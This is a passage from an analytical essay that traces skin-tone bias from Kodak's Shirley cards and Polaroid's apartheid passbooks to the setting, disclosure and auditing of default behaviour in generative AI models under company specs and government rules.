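Better films did not immediately end the problem. Syreeta McFadden, a Black photographer whom Roth quotes, began taking pictures in the 1990s and hated how colour film rendered brown skin. Her experience does not show whether film, exposure or printing was to blame in each case. Dated test pictures, measurements of successive films and internal memos would help separate these causes and provide stronger evidence of Kodak's priorities than more interviews.

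Darker skin reflects less light, so it needs more exposure on any film, and some argue that this physics, not prejudice, caused the difficulty. But manufacturers chose how wide a range of tones to try to record, which customers to consult and whose face to print on the card. Kodak later widened the range, which showed that at least part of the earlier limit could be changed, but not that the same film would have been possible or affordable in the 1950s.

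### Godard and Kodak film

GBH reports that the French director Jean-Luc Godard refused to shoot with Kodak film in Mozambique in 1978 because he considered it racist. Cho dates the refusal to a trip in 1977, citing a later article on photography. In a milder version from the Berlin film institution Arsenal, Godard realised while working in Mozambique in 1977 and 1978 that Kodak film could not expose dark skin accurately.

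Detailed histories of the trip do not clearly support the popular version. Fairfax's *Birth (of the Image) of a Nation* (2010) draws on the diary and photographs that Godard published in 1979. Godard went to help the new Marxist government plan a television service and to make a series of his own. Fairfax describes what went wrong with the project, including its cost and Godard's unfamiliarity with the country, but does not mention Kodak.

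The equipment makes a dramatic refusal less likely, though not impossible. Fonseca (2024), in *Godard em Moçambique*, describes a series planned for video, which would not have needed Kodak film. Fairfax describes a mix of video interviews, Super 8 and 16 mm film, and mainly black-and-white photographs. Godard complained about how colours looked in his diary entry for 30 August 1978, but he blamed the video equipment, which he thought too crude to record the beauty of a market.

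He may have criticised Kodak in an interview or a conversation that these histories leave out. Without his own words or a report from the time, the refusal is best treated as an unverified story, and the case against a single white reference does not depend on it.

### Polaroid and apartheid

The Polaroid protest is much better documented, but it was about South Africa's use of the company's products to make photographs for passbooks. The apartheid government forced Black people to carry these documents and used them to restrict where they could live and work. Two Black Polaroid employees in Massachusetts, Ken Williams and Caroline Hunter, discovered the company's connection to the passbooks in 1970. As African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* records, they responded by founding the movement of that name.

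In a letter that November, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1970) demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa, condemn apartheid publicly there and in the United States, and give its South African profits to African liberation movements. The letter does not mention how the film rendered skin. Polaroid first denied that the South African government used its ID-2 identification system for apartheid. According to a later pamphlet from the movement, the company then admitted that its equipment had taken about a fifth of the passbook pictures. Polaroid had withdrawn from South Africa by 1977.

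More recent accounts link the protest to a button on the ID-2 that increased the flash. Cho says the camera was deliberately modified to light up Black people's features. In an interview with the artists Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin, carried by Dawn, Broomberg argued that Black skin absorbs 42 percent more light and that the button boosts the flash by exactly 42 percent. He therefore believed that Polaroid had designed it for South Africa.

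The matching numbers do not support this conclusion. A face that reflects 36 percent of the light absorbs 64 percent. A face that absorbs 42 percent more than that absorbs about 91 percent and reflects about 9 percent. It would need about four times as much flash to send the same amount of light back to the camera. A 42 percent boost is only half a stop, so the two figures are not connected, even if both are right.

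*Polaroid and Apartheid* (2013), a post on the blog Polaroidland by a writer who also wrote a history of the company, offers a simpler explanation. It argues that Polaroid set the camera for white skin because most of its customers were white, and added the button for anyone with a darker complexion. According to the post, the engineers were thinking mainly of the American market for documents such as driving licences. The post cites no design records to prove this, but the explanation fits a camera that Polaroid sold in several countries.

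Either way, white skin was the standard setting and darker skin required an extra step. The South African case also shows that a technical improvement can harm the people photographed, since clearer photographs helped the government identify Black South Africans. Better colour would not have met the movement's demands.

### Digital cameras

Digital cameras removed some of these problems. According to 99% Invisible, they could record darker tones better than earlier consumer film, and people could adjust their own pictures without a one-hour photo lab. At the Hollywood lab that GBH visited, photographers could submit pictures with skin tones they liked, and staff made a personal reference for each photographer. But the lab still sometimes reset its machines to neutral using Kodak software that contained a Shirley from the 1980s.

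Other failures appeared in software that detects faces. ZUM describes a Hewlett-Packard webcam from 2009 that followed light-skinned faces but did not respond to darker ones. In 2010, a Nikon camera repeatedly displayed a prompt to Asian users asking whether someone had blinked. Failing to recognise faces is a different fault from printing them too dark, but Roth attributes both to companies that did not imagine or test the full range of their customers.

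Better equipment does not ensure good pictures either. Ava Berkofsky, a cinematographer on the television series *Insecure*, told the podcast 99% Invisible that lighting workshops at her film school never used a person of colour as a model. The podcast also describes how some 1990s comedies with Black casts, such as *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, overcorrected by using so much light that everything looked washed out. On *Insecure*, Berkofsky instead bounced light off white fabric to give the actors' skin a soft glow.

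### From the Fitzpatrick scale to the Monk scale

A company that wants to test its cameras or software on different skin tones needs a way to classify them. Many researchers adopted the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced in 1975 to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It sorts people mainly by how easily they burn and tan. The first version had four types, all for white skin, and dermatologists later added two for brown and black skin.

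That history makes the scale awkward for testing pictures. It sorts people by how easily they burn, which is useful to a doctor, but a camera responds to how skin looks. The types are also unevenly spread across skin tones, so a developer that collected equal numbers of faces for all six would take two-thirds of them from the original four.

In 2022, Google released the Monk Skin Tone Scale, developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk. Its ten shades, from light to dark, classify skin by how it looks rather than how easily it burns. It has more shades at the darker end, so testers can see differences between skin tones that would fall into a single category on the older Fitzpatrick scale. Testers also need more pictures, because dividing them among more categories leaves fewer in each and makes the results more subject to chance.

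A Shirley card showed technicians what a print should look like, whereas a ten-shade skin tone scale only helps auditors describe the skin tones in images. They still have to decide how often each shade should appear.

### How far the comparison with models holds

A portrait sitter's skin tone is already given, so a photograph that loses the details of a brown face has failed to reproduce something the system received. The nearest equivalent in a generator is a failed override, as when a model draws a man after a request for a woman. A default, by contrast, applies when nobody has described the person. The cards resemble a default more in the standard they set, in which white skin needed no special mention, than in their effect on prints.

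Customers received finished prints and rarely saw the reference card, much as users of an image generator receive pictures without seeing the instructions that shaped them. One dark print could look like a photographer's mistake. When the pupils at Perello's school opened their envelopes together, they could see that the same thing had happened to many of the darker-skinned children. Their comparison worked like a small audit, although they could not tell from it whether the camera, the film or the laboratory was responsible.

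The people whom the standard fitted badly also had to compensate for it. McFadden describes paying for better lenses and faster film, and placing people carefully in the light. Some instructors advised putting Vaseline on a subject's skin. A user who adds "dark-skinned" or "woman" to a prompt is also compensating for a default, though with much less work each time. In both cases, people close to the standard can make a picture without knowing that there is anything to correct.

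Skilled photographers could make the underlying problem less visible by compensating for it. Photographers such as Gordon Parks made outstanding pictures of Black life with the films of their time, which proved that good results were possible for darker skin but not that they were equally easy to get. A developer can confuse the two in the same way by pointing to a well-written prompt that produces the right picture, which shows little about how much effort other users need.

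The cards with three women appeared about four decades after the parents' complaints. Technical difficulty might explain part of the delay in changing film, but a new card needed only another photograph, so habit probably mattered more. A reference is also useful partly because it stays the same. According to 99% Invisible, for example, image researchers kept using a 1972 *Playboy* picture of the Swedish model Lena Forsén because it let them compare new compression methods with old ones.

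Generative models can change much faster than photography did. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people about three weeks after launch, and a developer can edit a system prompt without building a factory or replacing laboratory equipment. The comparison is therefore a warning about who notices a bad default and whose complaints count, but it is not evidence that correcting one must take decades.

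The physical limits of film apply least to image generators. A photographer with two children in front of the camera had to fit both faces into the range of the film. An image generator can give every face as much detail as the file format allows, so a developer cannot blame a shortage of light for a narrow range of people. Training photographs in which dark faces have lost detail could still pass on some of the old limitations.

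A printer also had a single target. The technician compared the laboratory's print with Kodak's and treated any difference as an error to reduce. For "a doctor", developers need a reference distribution rather than a reference picture, because one doctor cannot represent doctors in general. Even a card with three women would be a poor model for a default, since a generator that always drew the same three would match it perfectly.

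A photo laboratory wanted its machine to print the same negative the same way every time, so unexpected variation meant something was broken. A generator should vary some details and keep others fixed, so it can also fail by adding variety where it does not belong, as Gemini did with German soldiers.

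## Who decides model defaults and how they can be revised

Control over a generative model's defaults is more widely shared than control over Kodak's reference card was. Kodak chose the face on the card, and the people in customers' photographs had no say. The company that trains a model, the business that builds a product on it and the person who types the request can each change what the model fills in, but they can't all see the same things.

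### Control by developer, business and user

| Who | How they can change a default | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, in training | Chooses the data, the captions and the preference training | The training data and its own test results |
| Developer, in system instructions | Edits the hidden instructions for a chatbot or prompt rewriter | Those instructions and their effect in tests |
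| Business that deploys the model | Adds its own instructions or picks another model | Its own instructions and, in some systems, the revised prompt |
| User | Changes a setting, rewords the request or corrects the result | The request, the settings and the result |

Suppose the hospital press officer wants a picture of a female doctor. Adding "female" to the request changes one picture, if the model follows it. A new line in the design app's instructions could change pictures for all the app's customers, and a change in training could affect every product built on the model. The patients who read the leaflet can't make any of these changes.

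OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, says that a business using the API may not know that OpenAI has added instructions to the business's own. Users may not see either set of instructions.

A business that deploys a model can instruct it to favour the business's own products. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop called Acme tells its assistant not to bring up other stores and to steer questions about them back to Acme's products, and OpenAI wants the model to comply. But OpenAI forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI or any other language model provider as a goal, so it should tell a user on the free plan who is short of money that the free plan may be enough. When a shopping assistant keeps recommending one brand, the customer can't tell from the answer whether the cause is the model's default or a permitted instruction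 from the shop.

### Which defaults OpenAI lets others change

OpenAI gives every rule in its Model Spec a level of authority. Businesses and users can't override the rules at the top two levels, such as the ban on helping to build biological weapons. Most of the others are defaults, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference.

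Some defaults are easier to change than others. A hint is enough to override guidelines, which cover matters such as tone. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, because OpenAI wants any change in factual stance to be visible.

By that reasoning, a chatbot that switches from American to Chinese law because a question is in Chinese should say so. But the rule doesn't quite settle what the chatbot should do, because it has to interpret which country the question concerns, and it can describe the wrong country's law truthfully.

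OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The division of control changed little. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

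The new version also keeps objectivity as a strong default. According to 林's (2026) report for the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, users and businesses can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one just because it guesses the user would like it.

### What OpenAI wants models to do with unclear requests

Under the 2025 Spec, a model that can't tell what a user wants should give an answer that works under several readings of the request or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. To keep the model from asking trivial questions, OpenAI tells it to assume that users have goals similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being".

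That works well for the colour of a pen but is much less useful for unemployment insurance, because there is no average country to assume. If "average" means the most common kind of user, the rule amounts to a majoritarian default.

OpenAI is more cautious about agents that spend money or change files. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the model to book everything. The model replies with a short plan that assumes non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, then asks for approval before booking. The user answers one question instead of one for each gap. OpenAI also warns that asking for approval of trivial steps could train people to approve everything without reading.

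The October 2026 version treats ambiguity similarly. Mowshowitz reports that a model should cover the plausible readings if it can and ask for clarification when needed. Several new pages cover the use of information about a user from earlier conversations. The model should use this information without overgeneralising, overriding details of the request or exposing private facts, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible.

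Leaving an inference unstated is convenient, but it makes a mistake harder to notice. Someone who lived in Germany last year and has since moved to Austria may ask about benefits and get an answer about German ones, with no sign that the model inferred the country from an old conversation. Starting the answer with "In Germany" would be enough to reveal the assumption.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. Setting defaults involves many hard cases, because two reasonable people can want different things when they make the same request.

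The Spec describes what OpenAI intends its models to do, which can differ from what they actually do. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training can lag behind, teach the wrong thing or fail to carry over to new situations. GPT-5.4 came out about four months after the 2025 guidance on stating assumptions, but in Wen and colleagues' tests it still usually gave no indication that anything was missing when a research question lacked nearly all its details.

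### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, divides control among Anthropic, operators (its term for businesses that build on its API) and users. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators can adjust Claude's defaults within them, and users can adjust further where the operator allows it. Operators can also prevent users from changing a default, for example by fixing the language of the replies.

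Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to consider unstated standards. If an operator's instructions cover only support for one software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can usually answer, because the operator would probably want it to. In long tasks, where waiting for a reply wastes time, Claude should look for ways to ask a question without stopping work, or to make its choices clear and reversible. Under the ask-or-proceed rule, the only drawback of asking is then the time the user needs to answer.

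OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people to read and debate, while Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility. A user may therefore find it harder to work out what to expect from reading the constitution. Anthropic can also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters such as medical advice, so a default on that subject could come from those guidelines instead of the constitution.

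Anthropic has promised to be open, for example in its system cards, about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. That promise matters more for defaults than the wording of either company's document, because finding out how often a chatbot assumes the United States takes repeated measurement, not just a rule about respecting what users want.

### What image system cards disclose

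OpenAI published measurements of this kind for images in March 2025, but its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the later card for Images 2.5 contain none. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them, but outsiders can check less than they could before.

The newer cards do contain detailed results about harmful pictures. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules on subjects such as violence, hate and sexual content. One of the two new models let through a prohibited picture for 1.09 percent of the prompts, compared with 1.64 percent for the previous model, although the difference could be due to chance. These tests would not detect a narrow default. A generator that drew every doctor as a man could get a perfect score, since no single picture of a male doctor breaks a rule.

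The number of pictures needed is unlikely to be the obstacle. OpenAI tested the standard mode of Images 2.0 with 3,112 adversarial prompts. Running 30 ordinary requests 100 times each would take 3,000 pictures and give a margin of error of about ten percentage points on each request. It is harder to label people's apparent sex and race and to decide what to compare the results with. OpenAI faced the same difficulties when it published its figures in 2025, as did Google when it reported similar measures for Imagen 3 in 2024.

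Images 2.0 also introduced a thinking mode, which can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before drawing. This mode adds another stage at which the system can fill in details, so figures from 2025 are a poor guide to what current users get, even for the same request.

### What American and European rules require

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that cited AI-generated pictures that altered historical figures as an example of the problem. The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when people ask for facts, with priority for historical accuracy, and to be ideologically neutral. Their developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

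The order lists the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs as one form of the ideology it opposes. That description could cover a hidden instruction to vary the people in pictures, like the one OpenAI used with DALL-E 3. It seems not to cover a skew learned from training data, because nobody put it there intentionally. A generator that draws only white people for "a productive person" could therefore be acceptable under the order until its developer adds an undisclosed instruction to correct the skew. The developer's choices shape the pictures in both cases, so treating the inherited skew as neutral is hard to justify.

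The order is narrower than its title suggests, because it applies only to federal purchases of models that can write natural language. This would exclude a system that only makes pictures, but it is less clear whether the order covers a language model that rewrites prompts for an image generator. Developers can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing information such as system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

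The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 that turned the principles into contract requirements. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card, and must require a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They can request more detail about training and evaluation where they need it. The guidance does not require images to show any particular mix of people, and the reporting channel could also help reveal other unwanted defaults.

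The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't set default distributions either. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, not to an ordinary request for a picture of a doctor. For high-risk uses, the provider must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Where applicable, the documentation must include how they checked their data for identifiable biases. The companies must also publish a summary of the training content, so the public gets an outline of what went into a model but no figures on its outputs. Generated pictures must carry a machine-readable mark, which can show that a picture is artificial but not which of its details someone requested.

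### The case for and against state influence

The first argument for government involvement is that defaults also affect people who are not customers. Readers of the leaflet and female doctors have no contract with the developer and may never learn which model drew the picture. A government can represent them and require disclosures that no single user could obtain. It is also a large buyer and, like any buyer, may reasonably specify what it wants.

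On the other hand, defaults are an unusually discreet way to influence opinion. A government that objects to a newspaper's argument has to say so in public, but it could press a developer to change a system prompt without users knowing. The next administration could demand the opposite change. Government procurement rules can also affect other users, because a developer may prefer to maintain one model for everyone.

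Supporters of state rules can reply that defaults left to companies are still political, because a few firms set them under pressure from whichever customers complain. That is a good argument for public scrutiny, but a weaker one for letting officials choose the mix, since officials have no better way than the firms to decide between the rival standards for a good default.

Disclosure rules avoid most of these problems. A law could require a chatbot to name the country whose benefits it describes, or a developer to publish how its image model handles a common set of requests. Neither rule would dictate whom a system draws. Someone would still have to choose the requests and categories, and a government could bias those choices too, but outsiders could at least see and dispute them.

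### Revised prompts and published measurements

Showing users the revised prompt would let them catch some unwanted details before they use a picture. The developer would have little to build, since several APIs already return the text, but every user would have to read it. There is no direct evidence that ordinary users read it or that reading it changes what they accept. The results from code are discouraging, because most participants in Zhang and colleagues' small study did not notice that a service had been replaced.

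A revised prompt can also be complete without showing every default. If it mentions an engineer's helmet but not the engineer's sex, the image model determines the sex, and the user can't see that in the text. A short list of what the system added, with a button to change each item, would be easier to check than an 80-word description, but the finished picture would still need a separate check for details added by the image model.

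Published default distributions cover both stages because they describe the final output. The developer runs the tests, so a business choosing a model can compare the results without running its own. OpenAI's 2025 figures show that publishing these distributions is feasible and informative. It is unknown whether publication leads developers to improve their defaults, and they have a reason not to publish because they could lose users' trust.

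Publication could also encourage developers to tune a model for the listed requests. A generator might then draw an even mix for "a doctor" but remain skewed for "a surgeon". Keeping some requests secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder, but would also make results from different years harder to compare.

### Change logs

People can use a change log to know when to check a default again. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record many changes that users would otherwise only suspect. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard and light thinking times of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also shortened the extended setting, which people choose for more thorough reasoning. It restored that setting on 4 February and explained the error in the notes.

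The episode shows that a company can change a setting by accident. The log made the mistake public but did not prevent it, and OpenAI didn't say how it found the error. OpenAI shortened the standard setting based on what users as a group preferred, so people who wanted a slower, more careful answer had to know about the menu.

In its October 2026 release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI says that the new Spec "adjusts some behavioral defaults" but doesn't list them. Its separate Spec changelog gives more detail, including that the rule on side effects now has a lower level of authority. Mowshowitz still had a document made to compare the two versions line by line, which few users would do.

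Changes to defaults can also reach only some users, depending on what they pay. On the day OpenAI released the new Spec, it made GPT-6's chat responses more concise and less flattering for free users, but left the main version for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged.

Businesses face a similar problem when the model behind a name changes. The 24 November 2026 entry in OpenAI's API *Changelog* records that "chat-latest" now pointed to a newer model and would keep changing. An app that used "chat-latest" could therefore get new defaults without any change to its code. OpenAI recommends the GPT-6.2 family for products.

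The business can test for this, but small samples won't be enough. Suppose an update lowers the share of women in pictures of doctors from 50 to 30 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the business would need about 90 pictures from each version. Testing 20 different requests would take about 1,800 pictures per version, all of which would need labelling. A developer could do this once for all its customers and publish the results with the update.

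### Outside audits

Outside researchers have produced most of the public evidence about defaults, and they are free to ask questions a developer might prefer to avoid. Their independent work takes time and money. It also depends on access that the developer can withdraw, as xAI did when its API stopped returning revised prompts.

Audits go out of date quickly. Urman and colleagues published their audit 20 months after collecting DALL-E 3's outputs, and by then Microsoft had retired the model from Azure. The audit still revealed a general problem with prompt rewriting, but it came too late to get that version of DALL-E 3 corrected.

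Proof that an audit made a developer revise a default is scarce. Researchers would need to measure the default before the audit and again after the developer's response, and they would need some sign that the developer acted because of the findings. Repeating the same audit on each new version would supply both measurements.

Developers also test their own models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec. OpenAI tried to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. These tests can show whether a model breaks a rule about honesty, but measuring the distribution of its defaults would require sending the same request many times.

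### Complaints and public consultation

Developers can collect complaints with little effort because users find the problems. Complaints can lead to quick changes, as they did with Gemini's pictures of people, but Kodak took decades to change its reference card. OpenAI credits user feedback for changes to the tone and flow of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026.

Every user can judge tone, but many won't notice when an answer applies the wrong country's tax law. A complaint channel therefore works best for irritating defaults and worst for harmful ones that look normal. Automatic monitoring can catch some of the problems users miss. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week because its monitoring tools had detected more content flags. A similar tool could detect changes in how often answers mention each country, but it couldn't identify which country each user needed.

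A developer could also ask people what they want before complaints arise. In early 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives but had already influenced some changes. OpenAI later drew on further public input when it revised its Model Spec. These consultations concerned model behaviour in general, so they are only indirect evidence about whom an image model should draw.

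The same approach could produce a reference set, a collection of requests and acceptable results chosen with the groups they affect. Disabled people, for example, could help decide which requests to include and which portrayals are stereotyped. They should be paid for this work, since otherwise the people whom a default serves badly would also be correcting it for free.

A general survey would be a poor way to choose such a set. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. If six of them preferred one portrayal, the margin of error on that 60 percent would be about 30 percentage points. Recruiting more people from small groups solves this problem but doesn't settle who speaks for a group whose members disagree. A wider selection can also still be too narrow, as Kodak's card with three women was.

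### User settings

A setting can spare people from repeating the same correction. ChatGPT users can already choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. A similar setting for the country whose rules they need would take a few seconds to fill in. It would probably work, since once Okite and colleagues stated the user's location, nearly every answer fitted it.

In a real product, however, people would have to find the setting and keep it up to date, and research on defaults suggests many would leave it unchanged. Asking users for their country the first time it matters would reach more of them. If someone asks about a relative abroad, the answer should still be based on the country in the request, not the one in the setting.

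Settings are less promising for pictures of people. A user could ask for a varied mix of doctors, but an image model that can't reliably draw a woman as a mover won't become reliable just because the instruction comes from a menu. The setting would also reflect only the preferences of the person requesting the pictures, not those of the people who see them.
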